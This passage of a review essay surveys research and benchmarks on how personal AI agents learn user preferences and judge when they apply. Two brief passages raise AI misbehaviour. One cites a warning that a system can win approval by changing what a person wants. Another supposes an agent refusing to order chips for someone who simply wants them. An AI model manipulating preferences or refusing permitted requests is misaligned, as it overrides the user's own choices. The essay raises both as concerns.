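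Richer information about a person may also improve predictions. In the revised Stanford study, simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with an uninformed simulation 75%, much as Peng and colleagues would expect. Simulations given the interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed simulation 64%. A model seems able to learn to tell people apart if it has detailed evidence closely related to the questions it has to answer, but a personal agent will often have to act on evidence less closely related to the decision.

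### How well relatives do

Medical surrogates provide a human comparison for models' predictions. When a patient can no longer decide about treatment, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Those chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

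Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. On a set of relatively easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient personally gave the surrogates no advantage over a rule that treated everyone alike.

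More recent studies have found similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median agreement of 71%. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 667 people over 50 in Switzerland. On average, respondents correctly predicted 1.9 of their partner's three treatment choices. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

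When most people give the same answer, the scores of relatives as well as models can be inflated. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates were 96% accurate at predicting whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug for an imagined stroke. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so always guessing "yes" would have been slightly more accurate.

Patients also change their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, and in ten of them more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Surrogates therefore can't fairly be expected to predict a patient's preferences with 100% accuracy either.

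These figures are not directly comparable with JARVIS-Bench scores. Most of the medical questions had two main answers instead of four, and a spouse probably knows more about someone's taste in restaurants than about their views on ventilators. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a close relative would easily beat a model.

### Acting on what past sessions reveal

An agent has to carry out tasks as well as predict answers. In *ADAPTARENA*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) tested this on an online shop, a discussion forum and a map site. They invented ten people with 12 preferences each and had a language model use the sites as each person would, producing one recorded session per preference. The agent then received a new request that left the preference out. For example, when asked for the travel time between two places, it might have to work out from an earlier session that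 the person cycles.

There were 480 such tasks, half of which depended on one preference and half on two. The agent searched for the two past sessions that seemed most relevant, and a small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote down what they revealed about the person. Gemini 3 Pro performed best of the six models that carried out the tasks:

| What the agent had to go on | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The request only | 7.71% |
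| Two past sessions | 15.62% |
| A list of all the person's preferences | 68.33% |
| Only what the task required | 82.92% |

Two people who looked at 60 of the sessions identified the preference 85.83% of the time on average, so the preferences were not especially obscure. But they were shown the right session, while the agent first had to find it. Some of the failures are therefore probably due to the search or to GPT-5 nano, and a better design might do much better with the same histories.

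Models had difficulty choosing which preferences applied, even when they didn't have to find them. Given a complete list, Gemini 3 Pro still completed about 15 percentage points fewer tasks than when it received only the relevant information. Across the six models, agents acted in line with the right preference in 23% to 30% of tasks but completed only 10% to 16%. A frequent error was sorting products, for example by price, when the person usually filtered them.

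### What simulated users can show

The ten people in AdaptArena are fictional. So are the users on whom Xuan and colleagues trained their assistant, which did much worse when a different language model played those users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on customer-service tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

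Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people, behaved more alike and gave more favourable ratings. A personal agent that has practised only on such users may be poorly prepared for someone who leaves out details and gets annoyed when it guesses wrong.

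Simulated users are still useful for comparing designs. A developer who gives a fictional user a preference knows what the agent should find and can repeat the test as often as necessary. The results of such comparisons can also hold when the simulator changes. When Zhang and colleagues had a different model write the invented events for 15 people in JARVIS-Bench, five models' scores changed by up to 4.7 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

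The scores themselves are a much poorer guide to how often an agent will be right about a real person.

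## What can behavioural data not reveal, however much there is?

A woman has booked 20 flights, choosing the cheapest each time. She may like to save money, her employer may require the cheapest fare, or the booking site may sort flights by price and she takes the first result without looking at the others. She now asks her agent to book a private trip to see her sister. One flight costs $140 and has a six-hour layover, and a direct one costs $190. If she likes to save, the agent should book the $140 flight. If she was only obeying her employer, she would probably pay $50 more to avoid the layover. If she never saw the alternatives, the agent should show her both flights, because she may not know herself which she would choose.

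Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 60% that she likes to save money, 30% that her employer requires the cheapest fare and 10% that she never saw the alternatives. All three explanations predict that she will book the cheapest flight every time. As with the coffee runs in the locking example, neither 20 bookings nor 2,000 would change these probabilities.

Her agent's problem differs from the shortage of data that worries Kearns. An agent that is short of data can wait for more, because the remaining explanations predict different behaviour in situations the person will sooner or later meet. For example, each time the traveller with the stiff knee booked seat D, the booking counted slightly against "any aisle seat". The explanations for the cheap flights fit everything in the record equally well, so the record cannot show which is right. Only a different kind of observation could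 help. If the woman booked one private trip herself, the agent would learn more from it than from another 2,000 business trips.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not settle what she wants. They imagine an agent that knows her whole policy, that is, what she would do in every possible situation. Such an agent can predict her perfectly. But to do better than she would, for instance by catching a fee she always overlooks, it also has to know which of her actions serve her goals and which are mistakes.

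Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into two parts. The reward *R* scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns a reward into a policy, and contains all of her good sense, habits and biases. Her policy is *π* = *p*(*R*). The agent has *π* and must infer *p* and *R* from it.

Their first theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward, some planner turns that reward into *π*. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce *π*. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward, much as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 is not enough to identify them. Whatever the agent does, under some reward its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

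Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, which here means the pair that the shortest computer program can describe. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work, because three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

| How she plans | What she wants | What the agent would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same things whatever she wants | Nothing (every action scores 0) | Any flight will do |
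| Always takes the highest-scoring action | Whatever she in fact does (scores 1, anything else 0) | All her choices are right, mistakes included |
| Always takes the lowest-scoring action | Anything except what she does (scores 0, what she does −1) | All her choices are the worst available |

These pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits her behaviour can be. Applying the planner to the reward must produce her policy, so every fitting pair contains that policy and cannot be much shorter than it. Each of the absurd pairs is just the policy plus a few lines of code. The true pair also has to sort her behaviour into goals and errors, which probably takes a lot of extra information, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various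 goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of one person would have to include how strongly such things affect what she would pay for each product.

A fourth pair is a problem even if the true one is simple. It reverses both halves of the true pair, so that the person wants the opposite of what she really wants and reliably plans for the opposite of that. The behaviour is identical, and the description is longer by little more than two minus signs. For example, a woman who books cheap flights to save money would be described as wanting to waste it and consistently planning to do the opposite.

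How simple something is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and one could design a language in which a single character stands for the true pair. The theorem therefore requires a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition. An agent can't use this gap, though, because designing a language that exploits it requires already knowing the true pair.

### Assumptions that restore inference

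An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming something about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as sensible behaviour and cannot come from observation alone.

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what is best for them and their errors are random. The probability of a choice *c* is proportional to *e*^(*β* × *U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is its expected value to the person and *β* measures how reliably they choose the better option. With two options and *β* = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Requiring *β* to be positive rules out the possibility that the woman wants to waste money.

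Under this model, any error a person makes repeatedly looks like a preference. Suppose a booking site ticks a box by default that adds $15 of insurance, and the woman never notices it. If going without insurance is better for her by one unit of value, the model predicts a 27% chance that she buys it by mistake on any one booking, and about a four-in-a-trillion chance that she does so 20 times in a row. An agent that relies on this model will conclude that she wants the insurance and will keep buying it.

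Programmers could instead give the agent a list of known biases, but it would mistake any bias missing from the list for a preference. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour a more general assumption called resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. They think this may avoid the theorem's difficulty. A busy person may reasonably not check every box, so the 20 purchases are weak evidence. If she once spent ten minutes reading about the insurance and then declined it, that decision should count for much more. Armstrong and Mindermann considered related ideas and expected them to be extremely hard to put into practice. The agent would at least have to estimate how much thought went into each decision, which a list of purchases does not record.

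The same action can serve opposite goals, so it would help to see how a person reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Someone who could follow her reasoning would know which goal she had by whether she was calculating the odds or studying Bob.

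### Behaviour that people regret

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could refill it, but the guest may hope someone will move it out of reach. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to explain why people can spend hours on a website and wish they hadn't, even if its owners want to please them.

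They model a person watching videos as two decision-makers. After each video, the thoughtful one wants to go on with probability *q*. The impulsive one reacts only to the video on the screen, and with probability *p* it starts the next one before the thoughtful one can intervene. If a video that the thoughtful self wants is worth *v*, and every video costs *W* in time, then on average

videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

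net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Take *v* = 4 and *W* = 1. A user with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5 wants five videos on average and watches one more on impulse, for a net value of 5 × 3 − 1 = 14. A user with *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8 wants two and watches four more on impulse, for a net value of 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. Both watch six videos on average. Swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change how often each session length occurs, so a company that sees only session lengths can't tell these two users apart. If it makes its videos harder to stop watching, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them, until the user quits altogether.

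A personal agent that counts every accepted suggestion as a success can make the same mistake. Someone who agrees to a takeaway whenever the agent offers one at the end of a long day may wish it would stop. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of other data to the behavioural record, which for an agent might mean asking the next morning whether the takeaway was a good idea. Somebody still has to decide whether the evening's answer or the morning's counts. Kleinberg and colleagues side with the thoughtful self and acknowledge that this is a choice. It seems right for the chips, but less obviously right for a person whose thoughtful self never wants to take a day off.

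### Preferences that do not exist yet

Sometimes behavioural data fail to show a definite preference because the person doesn't have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic among others, argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. In their account, a person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another if possible, and finally decides.

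The woman visiting her sister may care about thrift, comfort and time with her family, but she may never have had to put a price on an afternoon with her sister. How she weighs these values could depend on whether the agent describes the direct flight as "$50 more" or as "home in time for dinner". The experiment with social security numbers is an extreme case, because the digits had nothing to do with the goods. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Two agents could therefore offer her the same choice in different words and correctly record opposite preferences.

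People also cannot always weigh their options against each other. Someone may be torn between a job near their ageing parents and a better job abroad. If they found the jobs equally good, an extra $10 in pay for one would settle the choice, but it would do little for someone who is torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, where the person neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. An agent that represents a person's preferences as numerical scores cannot express such a gap, and will present one job as the better choice.

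Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), add that preferences come in layers that can conflict. Someone may want to watch another episode, be asleep by eleven and become a person who reads in the evening, and it is unclear which of these preferences an agent should follow. They also warn that a system that helps shape a person's preferences can gain their approval by changing what they want.

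A person may also not have a policy yet for a situation she has never met. Suppose a woman's father goes into hospital for the first time, and her agent has to tell her colleagues why she will miss a meeting. She has always been frank with them about her own illnesses. This may be because she is an open person, or because her own illnesses are hers to talk about. Both reasons fit her past behaviour, but they lead to different emails about her father. The agent could ask her what to write, just as it would have to ask for the name of the ward. She already knows the name of the ward, but she may need to think about what to tell her colleagues.

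### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from such problems that a general-purpose assistant should not aim to satisfy preferences. Preferences are often incomplete, vary with context and change over time, so this aim gives the agent no guidance when two preferences conflict or when none exists. They propose that the agent instead meet standards for a good assistant that society would have to agree on. A good assistant is careful about applying a preference from one context in another. It explains hard choices and leaves the decision to the person. It respects the values behind a request, which sometimes take priority over the request itself, and it refuses to harm other people. On this view, a person's preferences are evidence about what good assistance is.

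One reply is that, as they accept, people can usually weigh cost against comfort in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, and a learned score can serve an agent well there. Such tasks are a good part of what personal agents do today. But this applies only within one context, and the 20 cheap flights show how narrow a context may have to be, since even business and private trips can be too different to share one.

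Others would keep preferences as the target but idealise them, so that the agent aims for what the person would want if they were well informed and had time to reflect. This solves the problem for the traveller who never saw the alternatives, and probably for the chips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard it as a partial solution. It doesn't settle what the agent should aim for when someone's values really change, for instance after the birth of a child, because neither the earlier nor the later self is better informed about what to value.

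An agent that puts a person's values above their requests may also refuse to order chips for someone who simply wants chips. The proposed standard includes respect for autonomy, but it does not say exactly when a value outweighs a request. It also cannot determine which flight to book, because two equally good assistants should book different flights for different people. Each assistant still has to learn about its own principal, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. For subjective common sense, their critique is most persuasive as advice about what to learn, because an agent that knows only what people choose will go wrong where their reasons for choosing it no longer apply.

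### The case for optimism

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an agent with no guide to human motives except simplicity, so it does not imply that a modern agent would be unable to work out what a person wants. People face the same problem in principle, yet they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about motives that do not come from observing behaviour.

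A language model can take such assumptions from its training text, in which people explain, excuse and regret what they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such models may approximate the meaning of many of the concepts people use to evaluate things, though they doubt that a language model alone is a good model of a person. A current model would assign almost no probability to a traveller wanting to waste money and repeatedly failing. It can also take into account that employers have travel policies, that people overlook boxes and that guests regret eating all the chips. The theorem still holds, because these assumptions don't come from the principal's behaviour, but it hardly matters in practice if the assumptions are true of her.

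The record of 20 bookings is also unrealistically thin. An agent that can see the woman's screen and email might find the company's travel policy, or notice that she never scrolls past the first result. Suppose it finds a message in which she complains that work makes her take the cheapest flight. If the chance of finding such a message was 60% if her employer does require it and 2% otherwise, the probability that her employer is the reason rises from 30% to 93%. Even 2,000 bookings could not have done this, because the explanations predict the same bookings but differ on how likely the message is.

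This argument is strong, and probably right for ordinary people with ordinary reasons. It is weaker for unusual people, because a language model's assumptions about motives describe what is typical. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested resembled the model's default answers more than the people they represented. Some reasons, perhaps including a stiff knee, also don't show up in on-screen activity. Finally, writing a message is behaviour too, and can have its own motives. For example, the woman may blame her employer because she is embarrassed about being stingy.

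### Two systems that watch the screen

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws conclusions about a person from whatever appears on their computer. A language model turns screenshots or emails into short statements about the person, each with a confidence from 1 to 10. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them. Some statements are plain facts, such as what someone's research is about, and others concern motives. For example, the system inferred from one participant's food deliveries that the person valued convenience and was willing to pay for it.

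In the first study, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails and each judged ten of its statements. They rated 76% of them as accurate, including all of those with a confidence of 10. In the second, the system watched five people's screens for five days, and 79% of its statements were accurate. These are good results for Llama 3.3, which is now an old model. One participant enjoyed planning trips, which a list of past bookings would not have shown. The system inferred this, so it offered a few ideas for a honeymoon instead of a finished itinerary.

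The confidence scores are less impressive. Shaikh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for an accurate statement, 0 for an inaccurate one), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on emails, where giving every statement 76% confidence would have scored 0.18. On screens it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every statement 50%. Shaikh and colleagues point out that the errors came mainly from too little confidence, which is safer than too much. But plain facts tended to get high confidence and uncomfortably personal insights often got low confidence, so an agent that acted only on the statements with the highest confidence would seldom act on a motive.

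It is also unclear how much a participant's agreement proves. One of the accurate statements was that the person values their privacy, which is true of nearly everybody, and several participants compared the system to a personality quiz. Nobody rated statements about a different person for comparison. Someone who orders a lot of food may also agree that they value convenience, even if they order it because their oven is broken. A few statements were wrong. The system took a phishing email as a sign of one participant's interests, and another participant said the emails in the account were "not representative of my life".

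*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, an agent that watches the user's screen, stores statements about the user with Shaikh and colleagues' method, and decides when to offer help. Coco learns by revising its own instructions based on which offers the user accepts or dismisses, when the user asks for help unprompted, and where the user seems stuck or repeats the same work.

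The researchers first tested Coco on recorded computer tasks, with a language model playing four users who wanted different amounts of help. With the best of three small models, learning raised the average F1 score from 0.19 to 0.48. The same model scored 0.39 when it read a description of the user instead. Coco also scored 0.39 without its memory of earlier activity, so continuous observation helped. But an agent that always offered help would have scored 0.44, judging by how often each simulated user wanted it. That agent would have pestered the two users who rarely wanted help, and Coco was far more selective.

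Ten people then used Coco for a week in their everyday work. Its F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515, counting a thumbs-up as a correct offer, a dismissal as an unwanted one and a request for help as a missed opportunity. Six people received no helpful suggestions on the first day, but all six received some later. The study had no comparison group, so part of the gain may come from people getting used to Coco. It also probably undercounts missed opportunities, because people don't always ask when they would like help. Most importantly, Coco learned from answers users chose to give, through thumbs ratings and requests for help, as well as from watching them.

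Neither study tested the problem of the 20 flights. A test would need people who made the same past choices for different reasons, and a new situation in which those reasons lead to different choices. JARVIS-Bench does not isolate the problem either, because a wrong answer there may be due to too few diary entries or to entries that fit several preferences.

The participants' data stayed private, but Shao and colleagues examined what Coco learned about one of the authors. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" in a document as a cue to offer help. By the fifth, it offered help when the author was filling in a TODO and kept quiet when the author was only reading. By the seventh, it had learned that the author welcomed help with missing text but preferred to insert checked material personally. This is a fairly subtle rule to learn in a week, but it doesn't include the reason for the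 preference. If the author doesn't trust Coco to copy the material correctly, the rule should lapse once Coco has proved reliable, but it should stay if the author likes to reread everything while inserting it.

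## How does an agent tell in which situations a learned preference applies?

Suppose a woman takes 100 flights. On 80 she travels for work and books an aisle seat. On the other 20 she brings her small son and books a window seat so that he can look out. An agent that records only the seats will learn to always book an aisle seat. This rule is right 80% of the time but wrong on every trip with her son, and another 100 flights in the same proportions would not change the rule.

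The Bradley–Terry model makes the same mistake. Fitted to her choices, it scores the aisle about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) higher than the window and treats the 20 window seats as random errors. In fact, her choices were perfectly consistent, but the agent left out the feature that decided them.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a missing feature hidden context: information that affects people's choices but that the learning system doesn't receive. They focus mainly on chatbots that learn from many people's feedback, but the same mathematics applies to one person in many situations. They prove that a system trained on comparisons in the usual way ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. With only two seats to choose from, the system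 therefore ranks first whichever seat the person preferred on most trips.

A majority vote ignores how much is at stake in each choice. Suppose the woman takes 80 work trips, on which the aisle is worth one unit more to her than the window, and 20 trips with her son, on which the window is worth ten units more. Compared with always booking the window, always booking the aisle gains 80 units and loses 200. The agent still learns to book the aisle, although the window would be better if it had to follow a single rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of the applicants are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to leave out information that the poorer applicants badly need. No method can reliably avoid this problem using comparisons alone, because they show which option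 was preferred but not by how much.

Their remedy is to learn a range of values for each option instead of a single score. Unlike the distributions in Lee and colleagues' method, this range can stay wide no matter how much data is collected, because it represents differences between situations rather than a shortage of observations. The method also yields *r*², the share of the variation in value that the recorded features explain. The researchers tested it on chatbot answers that raters had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without telling the system which criterion applied to each comparison. On the combined data, *r*² was 0.53, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the two separate sets.

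A system can then be cautious by giving each option a score near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, a standard system scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of the cautious system did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower.

For the woman's flights, a low *r*² would suggest that something was missing from the record, but not that it was her son. It could also mean that she was simply fickle, since the method counts inconsistency as hidden context too. The agent still has to find the right feature, which may be fairly easy if it has kept the details of each trip. Suppose it compares two hypotheses:

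- she books the aisle on 80% of flights, whoever is with her
- she books the aisle for work and the window with her son, with 5% exceptions

Each window seat with her son is 4.75 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first (0.95 / 0.2), and each aisle seat for work is 1.19 times as likely (0.95 / 0.8). Even if the agent gives the second hypothesis a prior of 1%, 10 trips in the usual proportions raise its probability to 47%, and 20 trips raise it to 99%. The agent can't make this comparison if it recorded only the seats.

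### Recording where a preference applies

The simplest way to keep the context is to store a separate entry for each one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, index every preference by user, context, type of behaviour and time. They use two contexts, work and personal life, and 14 types of behaviour, such as how much the agent explains, so each user has 28 entries at any one time. This works for the contexts on the list, but it doesn't settle what to do on a trip that is half work and half holiday. A more flexible record has four parts:

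| Part | The woman's seats |
|---|---|
| Default | Aisle |
| Exception | Window when her son is with her |
| Reasons | The aisle gets her off the plane sooner for her meeting; her son likes to look out |
| Overrides | Whatever she asks for this time; sitting next to her son |

An exception changes one preference, whereas an override can outrank several. For example, a traveler would set aside her preferences for both aisle and window seats to sit next to her son on a full flight.

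The reason for a preference is the part that helps most in new situations. Suppose she has a meeting in Berlin, and the only seats left are an aisle seat in row 31 and a window seat in row 4. An agent that had stored only her choice of aisle seats would book row 31, and she would wait for most of the plane to empty. If it had also stored her reason, that she wants to get off quickly to reach a meeting, it would book row 4. On her flight home she has no meeting to reach, so the reason no longer favours either seat. On a train to a meeting, the same reason favours a seat near the door, while her preference for aisle seats is of little help.

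A wrong reason can mislead the agent in just as many new situations. If she really books the aisle because of a stiff knee, row 4 is the wrong seat. The agent should therefore record whether the reason was stated or inferred, and keep her original choices in case it has to revise its explanation.

*Beyond Static Profiles* (2026) separates stable preferences, which hold in every context, from situational ones. This could save an agent some work, but few preferences are completely stable. Even a nut allergy, for example, shouldn't limit which cake someone orders for a party they won't attend.

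Li and colleagues show what can happen when an agent's notes lose the context of a preference. They simulated four users, who each gave an agent feedback over 99 sessions. When they told the agent which behaviour each context called for, it chose correctly in both work and personal contexts 99.5% of the time, averaged over four language models. When it had to rely on a file of notes from earlier sessions, it did so only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory. The file did improve its choices overall, from 49.6% to 59.2% correct. The test of both contexts covered only 18 preferences, so the drop may not be real, but the file clearly didn't help the agent tell work from personal life.

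In 26.9% of these cases, the agent with the file applied a preference from one context in the other. For example, one user asked it in a personal session to deal with one task at a time. The file listed this under a general heading, and with three of the four models the agent then also dealt with one task at a time at work, where the user wanted it to organise the topics instead.

### Jokes for the tax office

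Over-application is using a stored preference in a situation where it does not belong. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, March 2026, revised October 2026) tests for it by having a language model write to third parties on a user's behalf. Each of the ten fictional users has about 152 facts in memory, five of which are preferences about how the model should write, such as using emojis or a humorous tone. The 39 tasks are all formal. In one, the model writes to an official to sort out a tax discrepancy, a message where bold type is appropriate but jokes are not.

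Three of the researchers independently labelled which preferences suited each task and kept only the cases on which they all agreed. A language model then checked which preferences appeared in each message. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that appeared (ideally 0%), and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable ones that appeared (ideally 100%). The last two columns show the results for four models told to include only preferences that suited the task.

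| Model | Misapplied | Appropriately applied | Misapplied, with instruction | Appropriately applied, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6% | 82.9% | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 87.4% | – | – |
| Qwen-3 32B | 68.2% | 81.5% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| K-EXAONE | 60.3% | 86.1% | – | – |
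| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 68.8% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% | – | – |

In one striking failure, a message to a tenant-screening company compared the user's rental history to "a salad bar at a donut convention" because the user liked answers from a comedian's perspective. Another message presented a legal dispute as a school newsletter. All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so forgetting did not cause these failures.

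Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences more closely also over-apply them more. Their scores support this only weakly. Across the ten models, the correlation between the rates of appropriate application and misapplication is about 0.49, but it drops to 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small, old model that seldom applied any preference. The four models with the highest rates of appropriate application differ by about one point on that measure but by 33 points on misapplication. Comparing versions of the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning gives better evidence. Reasoning raised both rates in both model families tested.

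The extra instruction was very effective for some models. Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate fell by 74 points, while its appropriate application rate fell by less than four. The model could evidently identify that jokes are unsuitable for a tax official, but its responses didn't reflect this without the instruction. The instruction was much less effective for DeepSeek V3.2.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model has good generic common sense, because the researchers removed cases on which reasonable people might disagree. For example, they left out messages to an ex-partner about shared responsibilities, because the right tone may depend on the relationship. Removing such cases made the labels more reliable, but they are the ones that most need subjective common sense.

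### The same request in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models than BenchPreS did, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. For example, a user who likes mouth-numbingly spicy food asks what to order at a noodle place. In one situation he is eating alone, and in the other he is sharing his bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

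When the models could choose from four prepared replies, Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing suitably in both situations in 66.4% of pairs. When they had to write their own answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash did best with 18.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9%, Claude Opus 5 9.3% and Grok 4.6 3.6%. The models usually failed by applying the preference in both situations, which they did in 71% to 92% of pairs.

In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market with a prepaid wristband. The remaining credit covers only coffee from a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when choosing from prepared replies. When it wrote its own answer, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested coffee later at another shop. That advice follows the preference but doesn't help someone who wants a coffee now.

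An agent can't tell whether a preference applies by checking whether the memory of it is relevant to the request. Such a check marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of the situation pairs. A taste in coffee is relevant to every request for coffee, including those where the agent shouldn't follow it.

The free-answer scores may be somewhat harsh. They count even implicit use of a preference as applying it, and exclude answers that offer one suggestion for eating alone and another for company, which a user might find helpful. A language model checked the situations used in the test, while people reviewed only a sample of 200 from a revised version. But these problems probably don't explain the whole gap between how well models choose answers and how well they write their own. Even on pairs where a model had chosen a suitable answer both times, it applied the preference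 in both of its own answers at least 72% of the time.

A stricter prompt, which told the models that a preference can be true without applying to the current situation, raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.9% to 26.8%. But when the models chose from prepared replies, seven of the eight used the preference less often under this prompt in situations where it did apply.

### Working out what the person meant

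People usually leave out what they expect the listener to fill in. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, therefore treat the use of a memory as part of working out what someone meant by a request. In their notation, *i* is what the person intends, *q* is the request and *m* is what the agent remembers:

*P*(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *i*, *m*) × *P*(*i* | *m*)

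This is Bayesian updating, with the memories supplying the prior (the last term). The other term is the probability that the person would use these words if they had that intention. Suppose the woman with the small son writes "Get us to Lisbon on Friday". Her past flights make the aisle 80% likely and the window 20%. If she says "us" in 90% of her requests for family trips but only 5% of those for work trips, the word suggests a family trip and raises the probability that she wants the window to 82%.

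RPEval, a benchmark published in January 2026, labels a preference by whether an agent should ignore it, let it support the answer or let it dominate the answer. For a holiday dinner, an agent should ignore a habit of eating fast food on weekdays, let a liking for spicy food support its suggestions and let vegetarianism dominate them. An agent could also store these labels with a preference, to record how easily other considerations override it.

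People chose the right label 95% of the time, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3, the best of four models. The models had the most trouble with preferences they should have ignored. People recognised 86% of these, DeepSeek-V3 38% and GPT-5 12%, even though the prompt reminded the models to consider whether each preference applied.

Feng and colleagues improve on this with RP-Reasoner, which has the model rank the three labels twice, once by how well they fit the wording of the request and once by how likely someone with that preference is to want each kind of answer. It then adds the two rankings. This raised GPT-5's accuracy from 52% with an ordinary prompt to 76%, and GPT-5 recognised half of the preferences it should ignore, up from 6%.

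RP-Reasoner needs about twice as much computation as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and it makes some models miss preferences that they must follow. GPT-4.1 recognised all of these preferences with step-by-step reasoning but only 90% with RP-Reasoner, and DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90% to 78%. GPT-5 showed no such loss. For a vegetarian, one missed must-follow preference could matter more than several unwanted mentions of spicy food.

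Feng and colleagues also tested RP-Reasoner on past failures from a commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. By their strictest measure, it handled every preference correctly in 73% of these cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt. With a simple reminder to check whether memories applied, the ordinary prompt's figure fell to 13%. A similar instruction worked well in BenchPreS, so developers can't assume that a prompt that helps in one setting will help in another.

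### Three kinds of over-personalisation

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, another benchmark from January 2026, look more broadly at what can go wrong when a chatbot remembers its user. They distinguish three kinds of over-personalisation:

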